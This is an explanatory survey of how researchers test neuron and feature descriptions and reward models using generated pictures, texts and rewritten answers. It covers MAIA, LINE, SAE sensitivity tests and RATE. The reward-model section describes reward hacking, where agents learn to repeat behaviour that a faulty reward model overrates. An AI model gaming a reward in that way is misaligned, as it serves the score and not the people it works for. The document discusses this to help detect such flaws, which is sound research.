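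Rott Shaham and colleagues note that this test mainly compares labelling methods and is informative only if the methods lead to relevant prompts. If all three methods miss that a neuron also responds to teapots, the 42 pictures will probably not include a teapot.

### When the hypothesis chooses the test

Rott Shaham and colleagues name *confirmation bias* as one of MAIA's failures. In one run, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more than the real photographs had. It then stopped experimenting and gave a description specific to that picture. Its instructions to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in earlier experiments may have encouraged this. Under that rule, a surprisingly weak response is no reason to revise a label, even though it may show that the label is too broad.

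For the mug neuron in the previous section, a typical picture fits both "coffee mug" and "upright coffee mug with its handle visible", so it can't be used to tell which label is right. If the generator draws the standard view 95% of the time, ten generated mugs have a 60% chance of all showing it.

An adaptive search can make the bias towards prototypical samples worse than it is in a fixed test. The agent's first hypothesis determines which pictures it generates, and it bases its next hypothesis on those pictures. If ten rounds all produce standard mugs, for example, they provide little more evidence than one round.

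### Edits and counterexamples

Pictures are more useful when the remaining hypotheses predict different activations for them, such as a mug seen from above or a teapot in the pose of a typical mug. Paired edits are a good way to get such pictures. Features shared by the original and edited versions can't explain a difference in activation, so it matters less that both are otherwise typical. The result still applies only to that scene, and MAIA's editing tool starts from generated scenes.

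The image tools also tend to fail on unusual requests, which are often the most important ones. InstructPix2Pix had trouble with changes such as replacing a person with a vase, and Stable Diffusion often gave an attribute to the wrong object. Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA phrase edits as replacements ("replace the bow tie with a plain shirt") because removals failed more often, but some replacements failed too.

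In another experiment, the researchers told MAIA to look for counterexamples. They used a ResNet-18 trained on pictures of four dog breeds, in which each breed usually appeared against its own kind of background. A neuron that seems to detect a breed may therefore respond to the background. MAIA had to decide whether each of 50 neurons responded to a single breed in every setting, and reject any neuron it was unsure about. It often tested a neuron with all four breeds against different backgrounds. It accepted 22 neurons, and a classifier that used only these was 83.7% accurate on a test set with different pairings of breed and background. The original network reached 73.1%, and a classifier that used 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method from the same data reached 75.7%.

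This is stronger evidence than the activation scores, because the test pictures did not come from MAIA. But the conditions were favourable. There were only four breeds and five settings, all listed in the instructions, and the dataset's pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is closely related to MAIA's own generator.

Real photographs also help, since the agent's hypothesis doesn't influence what they show. MAIA's descriptions were worse on average with only generated pictures or only photographs than with both.

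### LINE: one generator for search and scoring

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler search. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five whose photographs activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, the language model Llama 3.1 8B proposes a new label, and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) draws five pictures of it with varied camera angles and lighting. The label's score is the neuron's average activation on these pictures. After a last attempt at a more general label, the method selects the label with the highest score.

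For one neuron in a network trained on scenes, the search began with "pool table", which scored 0.88, and "dumbbell", which scored 0.72. In the third round, "weightlifting" scored 1.46. The remaining rounds produced labels such as "heavy bar", "iron" and "weight bar", none of which scored above 0.72. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search concentrated too much on weightlifting and did not explore other things the neuron might respond to. This left the high score for pool tables unexplained. A neuron that detects recreation rooms might respond to both pool tables and weightlifting, but the search never tried that label.

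LINE's average AUC on CoSy was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the next best method, CLIP-Dissect. But CoSy's test pictures also came from SDXL. A label's score during the search is roughly

(average activation on real photographs) + (extra activation from SDXL's way of drawing it) + (chance).

Choosing the highest score favours labels with a large second term, and scoring with SDXL counts that term again. Suppose label A averages 3.0 on photographs and 3.2 on SDXL pictures, while label B averages 2.6 and 3.6. The search selects B, and a benchmark that uses SDXL also ranks B above A, even though A scores higher on photographs.

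Zaigrajew and colleagues checked for this by searching with a different generator, FLUX.1, while CoSy still used SDXL. They also measured how strongly a neuron's activations on real photographs correlated with scores from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, for how well each photograph matched the label.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE with SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
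| LINE with FLUX.1 | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| LINE, starting labels only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| Best other method on each measure | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.041 |

In this comparison, the shared generator appears to account for about a fifth of LINE's lead in AUC and a third of its lead in MAD. The rest could still partly come from tendencies that FLUX.1 and SDXL share, such as generating typical examples. LINE still leads on photographs, but only by a small margin.

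The third row shows less benefit from iterative search. Ten rounds of revision raised the AUC by 0.05 and the MAD by 0.70, but the correlation by only 0.002. On three of the six networks, the starting labels had a higher correlation than the revised ones. Most of the gain from revising labels therefore appears only on generated pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that a search score closer to the correlation might work better in practice.

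They also tested some labels by editing real photographs, which avoids starting from a typical scene. Removing the volcano from a photograph reduced one neuron's activation to almost zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. In other cases the editor left the object in place or changed unrelated parts of the picture. The photographs also activated the neuron strongly to begin with, so almost any large change would probably lower the activation. Removing a different object from the same photographs would show how much of the drop is due to the labelled one.

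### A filter that is also the yardstick

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, generate pictures only after choosing candidate labels. Their method first drops neurons whose strongest activations are not far above their median. For each remaining neuron, it groups the photographs that activate it most and uses CLIP to find labels for each group. It then generates pictures of each label and calculates the *activation rate*, the share of those pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real photographs do. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, so the second label was probably wrong.

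The method discards labels whose rate is below the average. Ji and colleagues then compare methods by the average rate of the remaining labels, and report 86.3% for theirs and 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50. But dropping low scores raises an average even if no label improves. For example, five labels with rates of 100, 90, 80, 50 and 30% average 70%, and dropping the two below 70% raises the average to 90%. Without the verification step, the method averaged 72.9%, so this step accounts for nearly half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect.

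Some evidence suggests that verification also improves the labels. The true class names of output neurons are known, so their labels can be checked against those names without generated pictures. Verification raised the similarity between label and class name from 0.766 to 0.791, but CLIP-Dissect scored about the same, at 0.787.

Verification also depends on what the generator can produce. The average rate was 75.5% for a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures looked quite different from aerial photographs, so a low rate there may be due to the generator.

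### Describing monkey neurons in words

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. They found the 15 photographs that should activate each neuron most by using *digital twins*, which are networks trained to predict how the recorded neurons respond to pictures. Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned these photographs and summarised the captions in one description per neuron, and Imagen 4.0 generated new pictures from that description. They did not use the test results to revise the descriptions.

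For 96.1% of 205 neurons in area V4, a middle stage of visual processing, the best generated picture had a higher predicted response than 95% of natural photographs. The researchers had shifted, rotated and resized the pictures to suit each neuron. Random photographs with the same adjustments reached this level for only 8.8% of neurons, so the descriptions do contain relevant information. But a description passes if a single picture works, so passing is weak evidence that it covers the full range of images the neuron responds to. For a neuron that responds to eye-like shapes, the generated pictures showed glossy round forms but not the full variation in background colour.

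Lad and colleagues also tested the low end of each neuron's range by describing what suppresses it. In V4, pictures made from these descriptions pushed 97.6% of the 166 neurons tested below the 5th percentile, compared with 13.3% for random photographs.

These tests measured the digital twins' predictions, not the responses of live animals. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin also learned from data that overlaps heavily with ImageNet, the source of the photographs. Lad and colleagues warn that this overlap may inflate the success rates. The results for random photographs show that the overlap can't fully explain those rates, but they don't show whether the descriptions hold for very different kinds of picture.

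### Agreement with experts

Another way to judge an agent is to compare its descriptions with those of human experts. The experts compared with MAIA used the same tools, including the same image generator, so any agreement could be partly because both sets of tests lacked the same images.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examine such comparisons for language models. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, designed experiments to explain components already described in six published analyses. It agreed with the published descriptions about as often as a baseline that interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass. The comparison didn't take into account that the agent could test its hypotheses on new kinds of prompt, while the baseline couldn't.

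The published descriptions may themselves cover only typical behaviour. Researchers had called one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it mainly draws information from the word or word piece just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 varied texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Grading against the published label would mark an agent correct for repeating it and might mark an agent wrong for noticing the exceptions.

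Agreement with published analyses may also come from memory. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the components of one published analysis and their roles, and for another it guessed an explanation similar to the published one. To test whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results. Agreement dropped sharply once more than about 70% of the data was scrambled, so the agent was not relying on memory alone.

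They propose a check that needs no expert descriptions. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. In four of five tasks, groupings that did better on this check tended to match the experts' groupings more closely. The check can support a claim that two components belong together, but it doesn't test the description of what they do.

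## Testing features of language models with generated text

Researchers describe the features of language models much as they describe neurons in image models. They collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, has many such descriptions.

Most of these features come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that represents a model's activations as a few active features out of a large set. Developers train it to reproduce the original activations as closely as possible while leaving most features at zero. The number of features in the set is the SAE's *width*, which can be a million.

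### What the strongest examples can't show

Suppose 1,000 texts in a collection contain a harmful request, and a feature activates on 100 of them and on nothing else. Its strongest examples all contain harmful requests, so "harmful requests" looks like a good description. But the examples would look just as good if the feature activated on all 1,000. What separates the two cases is the feature's *sensitivity*, the chance that it activates when the thing it supposedly detects is present. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this the precision of a label.)

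Some recent work still judges features by their activating texts alone. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model gives a feature the top score for consistency if nearly all the activating passages share one clear property. The feature in the example would easily get that score. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the model that writes the descriptions texts from every level of activation, including some where the feature is inactive. This helps prevent descriptions that fit only the strongest examples, but a handful of inactive texts will rarely include a harmful request that the feature missed.

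In 2024, Turner, Jermyn and Batson looked for such misses in real text in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*. They had the language model Claude rate how relevant certain concepts were to 160,000 snippets, then checked whether a well-known feature for each concept was active in the most relevant ones. The features were mostly inactive in those snippets. For example, a "brain sciences" feature did not activate anywhere in a passage about scars that stop nerve fibres from growing.

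Turner and colleagues used real text because a model then only has to recognise a concept, not reproduce all the ways people write about it. However, their snippets contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test a feature for it, whereas a generator can write as many as a tester wants.

### Writing texts from a description

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They took 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions, written by GPT-4, had scored at least 0.8 on an earlier measure. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 matching words or phrases and put each one in a sentence. The neurons activated on only 64% of these, and only 50% of the real passages that activated a neuron fitted its description.

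The earlier measure missed this because it used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds to "2000" but its description is "years 2000 and 2001", the mistake shows up only when one of the random texts contains "2001".

One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on a sentence containing "Wednesday" but not on one containing "Thursday". The description may be wrong because the neuron detects something narrower, or the neuron may detect days of the week, but unreliably.

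### Writing texts from examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the description. Their test has four steps:

1. Search two million tokens of real text for passages that activate the feature, and keep 15 of them. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a random draw that favours stronger activations. Each passage consists of the activating token and the ten tokens on either side.
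2. Show all 15 to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts that keep what the examples share and vary only in the ways that they vary.
3. Run ten of the new texts, all from a single request, through the model and the SAE.
4. Count the share that activates the feature. This is its sensitivity score.

For their main sample, they drew 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed features with fewer than 15 activating passages and those that stayed inactive on more than a tenth of their own shortened passages, which left 2,061.

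Most of these features scored well. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it, so these features looked easy to understand.

Ten texts are a small sample, but chance explains few of these cases. If every feature really activated on 86% of such texts, which is close to the average for SAEs of this width, about ten of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less by bad luck, and practically none would score 0.2 or less. (This treats the ten texts as independent. Texts from one request may share a flaw, which would make low scores by chance more common.)

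### Whether the failures are genuine

A feature can also fail the test because GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. To check this, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 generated texts that had failed to activate highly interpretable features with 24 real activating texts and 16 texts generated for other features. Raters who didn't know where each text came from compared it with several of the feature's activating examples. They judged 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts (standard error about 8 points), and only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated". The generated texts could be somewhat worse than the real ones, but unsuitable texts don't explain most of the failures.

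Raters may still overlook details that a feature depends on, such as the position of the important word. A feature's activation at a word depends only on that word and the text before it, and the real examples had ten tokens before the important word. In about 30% of the generated texts, the word meant to activate the feature had five or fewer tokens before it, and these texts failed more often. Eight highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and early placement may be the reason for three of them. The "Thursday" sentence in the 2023 test may have the same problem, since it begins with that word.

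The researchers also measured whether the generator had copied its examples. They looked for runs of identical tokens that ended at the activating token.

| Pair of texts for the same feature | Share at least 2 tokens | Share at least 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two real examples | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| One generated, one real | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Two generated | 27.9% | 4.3% |

The generator rarely copied long passages, but its texts were more similar to one another than the real examples were. Overlap in wording is also a weak test of whether texts vary in meaning, as Karouzos and colleagues found with stories.

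### What failing and passing show

Lack of variety in the test texts matters much less when a feature fails a test than when it passes. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *SAGE*. SAGE is an agent that writes test texts for a feature and accepts, rejects or refines descriptions of the feature, somewhat as MAIA does for image neurons. Neuronpedia described one feature as detecting English negative contractions with "n't", but the feature did not activate at all when the agent tried "won't" and "don't". After further tests, the agent narrowed the description to "can't".

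"Won't" and "don't" are among the most typical negative contractions, so two short texts containing them were enough to reject the broad description. If the agent had instead written ten sentences with "can't", all ten would have activated the feature, and both descriptions would have passed the test.

To put numbers on this, suppose typical texts make up 40% of all texts that fit a description. If a feature activates on a share a of the typical texts and a share b of the others, its overall sensitivity is

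0.4a + 0.6b.

If a is 0.2, the overall sensitivity can't exceed 0.68, even if the feature activates on every unusual text. If we assume that unusual texts are no more likely to activate the feature than typical ones, it can't exceed 0.2. But if a is 1, the overall sensitivity can be anything from 0.4 to 1, and the same assumption doesn't narrow the range.

That assumption can be wrong. When Turner and colleagues looked at passages that the "brain sciences" feature had missed, they found another feature that tended to activate very close to the word "brain". Several features may divide up a topic, and the one a researcher picks may not cover the most obvious cases. Its failure on typical texts is still evidence that it doesn't detect the whole topic, but the SAE may represent the topic well enough with several features.

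In the test by Tian and colleagues, the generated texts are typical of the feature's strongest examples, so passing is even less informative when the concept is broad. If all 15 examples of a "harmful requests" feature are requests for instructions on building weapons, the new texts will probably be about weapons too. The feature could then score 1 and still fail to activate on any request for help with fraud. A text also counts as a success even if it activates the feature only weakly.

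The filtering also limits the results. It has a good purpose, because a feature that needs a long passage would fail on short texts for lack of context. But it removed 79% of the main sample, including all the rarest features, and the remaining features are probably simpler than average. The share of insensitive features in the whole SAE could therefore be quite different from the 82 in 1,347 found here.

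### Sensitivity in wider SAEs

Developers make SAEs wider to find more specific features. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so the share of generated texts that failed roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven types of SAE they tested at smaller sizes. The filter removed 51% of features from the narrowest of the large SAEs but 79% from the widest, so the averages cover somewhat different kinds of feature. But the decline remained when the researchers changed the filter's threshold or adjusted for how often features activate.

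*Feature absorption* is a likely contributor. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time, so a general "math" feature may stay inactive on a text about algebra when a narrower "algebra" feature is active. A wider SAE can learn more of these narrow features.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, point to a different cause in *TopK* SAEs, which allow only the k highest-scoring features to be active. They had GPT-4o paraphrase real texts, checked by hand that the meaning was the same, and measured how often features stayed active. In SAEs for GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497. Making the SAE four times as wide hardly changed the average (0.575 and 0.570). A larger k activates more features that score just above the cut-off, and a small change in wording can move them below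 it. Of the active features closest to the cut-off, 94% became inactive after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

This doesn't explain why, among the larger SAEs of a given width, those with more active features had slightly *higher* sensitivity. The two studies differ in several ways. The GPT-2 SAEs had at most 12,288 features, and the researchers averaged the model's activations over each whole text. Testing a feature on a paraphrase is also different from testing it on a new text with the same pattern. A feature that detects a particular word should become inactive when the paraphrase replaces that word, so some of the measured loss may be correct behaviour.

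### A poor description or an insensitive feature

Leaving out the description shows whether a feature is reliable, but people who use features mostly rely on descriptions. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, compare a feature with its description in several ways. Their *Clarity* score uses texts that a language model writes from the description. It compares the feature's activations on these with its activations on random natural texts, and equals

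|2 × AUC − 1|,

so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. *Responsiveness* uses the same formula, but with natural texts that a language model has rated for whether they fit the description.

One feature responded to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its description was just "belt". Texts about ordinary belts didn't activate it, so Clarity was low. Responsiveness was high because the natural texts that activated the feature did contain the word. Puri and colleagues take this combination as a sign that the description is close but not precise enough. The combination became more common in wider SAEs. With Neuronpedia's descriptions, average Clarity fell from 0.43 to 0.29 between SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features, while Responsiveness fell only from 0.67 to 0.64.

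But an insensitive feature could produce the same pattern. Suppose "belt" were the right description, but the feature activated on only a third of the texts about belts. Clarity would be low, but responsiveness could still be high, because few of the natural texts with weak or no activation would mention a belt. The comparison would therefore leave out most of the belt texts on which the feature failed to activate.

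Writing one set of texts from the description and another from activating examples separates the two explanations better.

| Texts from the description | Texts from the examples | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few activate the feature | Most activate it | The description is too broad or wrong |
| Few activate the feature | Few activate it | The feature is insensitive, or depends on something that is hard to notice |
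| Most activate the feature | Most activate it | The description fits, at least for typical texts |

Tian and colleagues saw a hint of the first case in early trials. When they added an automatic description to the examples in their prompt, the generated texts became less likely to activate the feature. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

Another way to find out is to change the description and leave the feature alone. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, compared descriptions from different sources for the same 300 features in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a generated text as a success only if it reached half of the feature's highest recorded activation, a much stricter standard than any activation at all. The success rate was 34% with Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 54% with GPT-5's and 58% with those from their own model. The features were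 the same each time, so the default descriptions caused a large part of the failures. (Their model learned from the strongest activation that each description produced, a reward that can favour descriptions that are too narrow.)

None of the texts written from the description "references to naval ships and their specifications" activated one of their features strongly enough. All the texts written from a second description did. It described the feature as being about shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for Royal Navy ships, including cancellations and the ships' fates. Anyone who trusted the first description would have concluded that this was an insensitive feature for naval ships, when it responded reliably to a narrower topic.

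## Testing reward models with generated behaviour and rewritten answers

A faulty reward model can do more damage than a misleading description of a feature, because developers train agents and chatbots to earn high scores from the model. An agent that comes across behaviour the reward model overrates will learn to repeat it, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Developers want to find such behaviour before training the agent, but their data may contain no examples of it.

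*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed generating the examples a reward model learns from. In its method, ReQueST, a generative model produces short sequences of behaviour, called *trajectories*, that may never have happened. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns from the labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned, and an agent acts on it only after that.

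### Choosing which trajectories to show

ReQueST searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J(τ) estimates how useful it would be to have the trajectory labelled, and p(τ) is its probability under the generative model. There are four versions of J, and each produces its own queries:

- *High predicted reward* finds behaviour that the reward model scores highly. If the person labels it neutral or unsafe, the query has exposed an opportunity for reward hacking.
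- *Low predicted reward* finds behaviour that the reward model considers unsafe. This adds examples that are rare in ordinary data and lets the person check them.
- *Disagreement* uses the fact that the reward model consists of four networks with different random starting points. It finds trajectories that the four classify differently, where a label is likely to change the model.
- *Novelty* finds trajectories far from those the person has already labelled, whatever their predicted reward.

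The second term keeps the queries plausible. Suppose an ordinary trajectory has J = 1 and log p = −10, and a strange one has J = 3 and log p = −40. With λ = 0.1, their totals are 0 and −1, so the search returns the ordinary one. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.9 and 2.6, so it returns the strange one.

This is similar to how Nguyen and colleagues searched for pictures that activate a neuron. In ReQueST's experiment with handwritten digits, the plausibility term is likewise a penalty on the size of the generator's input code. A very heavy penalty would pull every query towards the same central digit, whichever J the search used.

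### Plausible queries and informative queries

Reddy and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. The "users" were programs that knew the correct labels.

| Task | Training situation | Test situation | Best plausibility setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Digits 5 to 9 | Digits 0 to 4 | Intermediate |
| Navigating a square | Start near the goal | Start near a trap | None (λ = 0) |
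| Car racing game | Ordinary track | The same | Strictest (λ = ∞) |

In the navigation task, an agent that starts near the goal rarely comes near the trap. Two comparison methods used queries only from real trajectories in the training situation, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time in the test situation. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. The queries also exposed potential reward hacking. Early on, the reward model predicted high rewards for continuing past the goal in the same direction. The high-reward queries included positions there, and labelling them "neutral" corrected the mistake.

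The researchers designed this task as a sanity check in which unrealistic queries should perform best. Each query was a single jump from the starting point, and with λ = 0 the search could generate a jump much longer than any real move. If the search had been limited to feasible moves, it could not have generated a query about the trap.

Car racing gave the opposite result. In the strictest setting, where each state has to follow from the previous one under the generative model, the most "novel" trajectory was a car standing still, which is unusual but possible. With λ = 0, the car drove towards the white area beyond the edge of the map. A person would find that behaviour hard to label, and the label is unlikely to be useful to a real agent.

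The best setting therefore depends on how much the situations in use will differ from those in training, which a tester may not know. When the digit and navigation tests used the training situation, ReQueST did no better than methods using real trajectories, and sometimes did worse. It also benefited from what its generator had learned. The digit generator was trained on all ten digits, so it could produce the zeros to fours that the comparison methods' queries never included.

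Testers of language models now often state the plausibility requirement in words. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, includes a prompt for generating an answer with a specified fault "while still looking like a natural model output". A requirement in words has no λ to adjust, and this one makes a chatbot's usual output the standard of plausibility.

### Answers that differ in one trait

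Researchers often test a language reward model by giving it two answers to the same prompt and calling the one with the higher score its preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to measure how length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness affect the preference.

The researchers collected 100 questions for each trait. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the trait, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote determined the preferred answer.

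The study reports two numbers for each trait. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with the trait. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's.

On average, four reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. People preferred the longer answer in 33.7%. The models preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 20.9%. Miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% over the five traits.

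The models did worse on jargon than the difference in skew suggests. If the models and the people had chosen independently at those rates, they would have disagreed on 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 49% of pairs. The actual disagreement was slightly higher, so a model's choice gave practically no information about which answer people preferred.

Structure had the highest skew but the lowest miscalibration, about 13 to 15%, because people also preferred the structured answers nearly every time. The models therefore have almost no problem with structure by this measure, but it can't show whether the lists were better answers or only looked better to both people and models. (The paper's appendix prints the prompt for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure. This is presumably a copying mistake, since a prompt that removed only flattery could have left both answers as lists.)

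### What else a rewrite changes

These numbers are reliable only if the rewrites change nothing but the feature being tested. One of the paper's examples lengthens an answer about exercise, but also adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. In another, the vague answer is a series of short points with headings and the specific one is in paragraphs, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists.

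A rewrite can also make prose more conventional. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three language models revise personal narratives and measured perplexity with GPT-2, which did none of the rewriting. Perplexity fell by 22.6% with GPT-5.4, 9.4% with Claude Sonnet and 4.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt was general, so a request to change only one trait might have a smaller effect.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites because of a method by Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*. To test the method, its developers chose a trait that should not matter to a reward model, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos to the reviews that did. GPT-4o fixed the typos whenever it rewrote a review, although nobody had asked it to. One review received these scores:

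| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points (−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0). Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is sensible because GPT-4o had corrected the typos in both. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

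The correction can matter for traits that people care about, such as length. One short answer about video games, typed without capital letters, scored 0.117. GPT-4o rewrote it to be longer, which scored 0.155, then shortened that rewrite, which scored 0.147. The apparent benefit of length falls from 0.038 when the longer version is compared with the original to 0.007 when it is compared with the shortened rewrite. On several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with their method than by comparing long and short answers in a dataset.

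The proof that the method works needs two assumptions. Accidental changes, such as fixing typos, must not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the trait. Their effect on the score must also simply add to the trait's effect:

score = (part that depends on the trait and the topic) + (part that depends on accidental changes).

The second part then has the same average in both rewrites, so it cancels. In the vagueness example, it would not cancel if adding vagueness tends to produce a list and removing it tends to produce paragraphs.

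The rewriting error would also fail to cancel if each rewrite polished the prose a little. Suppose the second rewrite scores 0.3 points higher as a result. RATE starts with some answers that have the trait and some that lack it, so this error raises some estimates and lowers others. Bharadwaj and colleagues always added the trait first and removed it second, so the version without the trait would get the extra 0.3 every time, and the test would understate how much the reward model favours the trait.

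RATE makes the comparison fairer by using GPT-4o's prose for both answers, which also moves the comparison further into the generated distribution. Even when the cancellation works, the test could therefore miss a bias. For example, a reward model might penalise length only in rambling, badly organised answers, and few of those may remain after two rewrites.

### How a shared taste can hide an error

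Suppose a reward model's score is

quality + c × conventionality,

with c = 0.5. An excellent but unusual answer has quality 5 and conventionality 1, so it scores 5.5. A slightly worse but standard answer has quality 4 and conventionality 4, and scores 6. The reward model puts them in the wrong order. If a generator writes both answers in the standard manner, the scores are 7 and 6, which is the right order. The bonus for conventionality is the same on both sides, so the test would give this result for any value of c and with any number of pairs.

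For this to happen in practice, four things have to be true:

1. Human raters favour conventional answers more than their quality justifies.
2. The reward model learns this taste from their ratings.
3. The generator writes mostly conventional answers, so the answers in a test pair rarely differ much in this respect.
4. The people who check the results have the same taste and don't notice the error.

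*Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer ratings to measure roughly how much raters favour conventional text, although some of the measured effect may be real quality. There is also good evidence that generators write conventionally. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of open models through training. The fully trained models' stories were about 8% and 24% less surprising per token than the base models' stories, as measured by a base model from the other family.

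The evidence that reward models learn raters' bias towards predictable text is weaker. Skobelev and colleagues point out that a reward model that fitted the ratings perfectly would keep the raters' bias, but this is a theoretical argument. Nik Khah and Bahreini also had their models judge which of two stories by other models was better. Training shifted no judge's choices towards the more predictable story by even one percentage point, though their data can't exclude a shift of about five points on the pairs that differed most. These were small general models answering a question about fiction, and a dedicated reward model could behave differently.

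Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did test dedicated reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They measured whether scores rise or fall when an answer is unusually probable under one language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. But the measure subtracts how probable the answer is under other models, so it detects a bias related to one model's style and gives little evidence about conventional writing in general.

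Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, ran a more direct test for image generators, using 45,400 generated pairs of pictures. In one example, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. One picture shows a cockroach and the right number of branches, and the other shows a cat and the wrong number. Many automatic scoring methods, including reward models trained on human preferences, frequently scored the cat higher, while people were more likely to choose the correct picture. A scorer that can't count branches would also fail some of these pairs, so not every failure is due to the typical animal. The test could expose the problem because its prompts to the generator named the cockroach. If they had said only "animal", the generator would probably have drawn something like the cat both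 times.

The best evidence that generated answers make a scorer look better than it is comes from school mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 exam answers from high-school students and had language models imitate students to write another 224 answers to the same 14 problems. Human experts graded both sets, and then four language models did. The table shows how often a model's grade differed from the expert's by at least two points.

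| Model used as grader | Generated answers | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

The generated answers were easier to grade even though the experts' annotations yielded more erroneous passages in them (328) than in the students' answers (278). The generated mistakes resembled one another more and were easier for a language model to predict. When Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly graded student answers in a standard format, 89% of the grades were still at least two points off, so untidy presentation explains little of the difference. However, software had transcribed the students' handwriting and translated it into English, which may have introduced errors. The graders were also general models following a marking scheme, so the size of the gap may differ for trained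 reward models.

In the human check, the reward models showed almost no error on structure, as expected from the argument. A shared taste for lists could explain this, but so could lists being good answers to those questions. None of these studies has traced a single reward model from biased ratings to an error that a generated test missed.

### Tests from 2026

Several newer tests use generated answers whose correctness is known, so they do not rely on human taste. Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B attempt grade-school mathematics problems many times, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each. The model then expanded the correct answer from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several recent ones picked it less often when it was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to it. Their developers had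 selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

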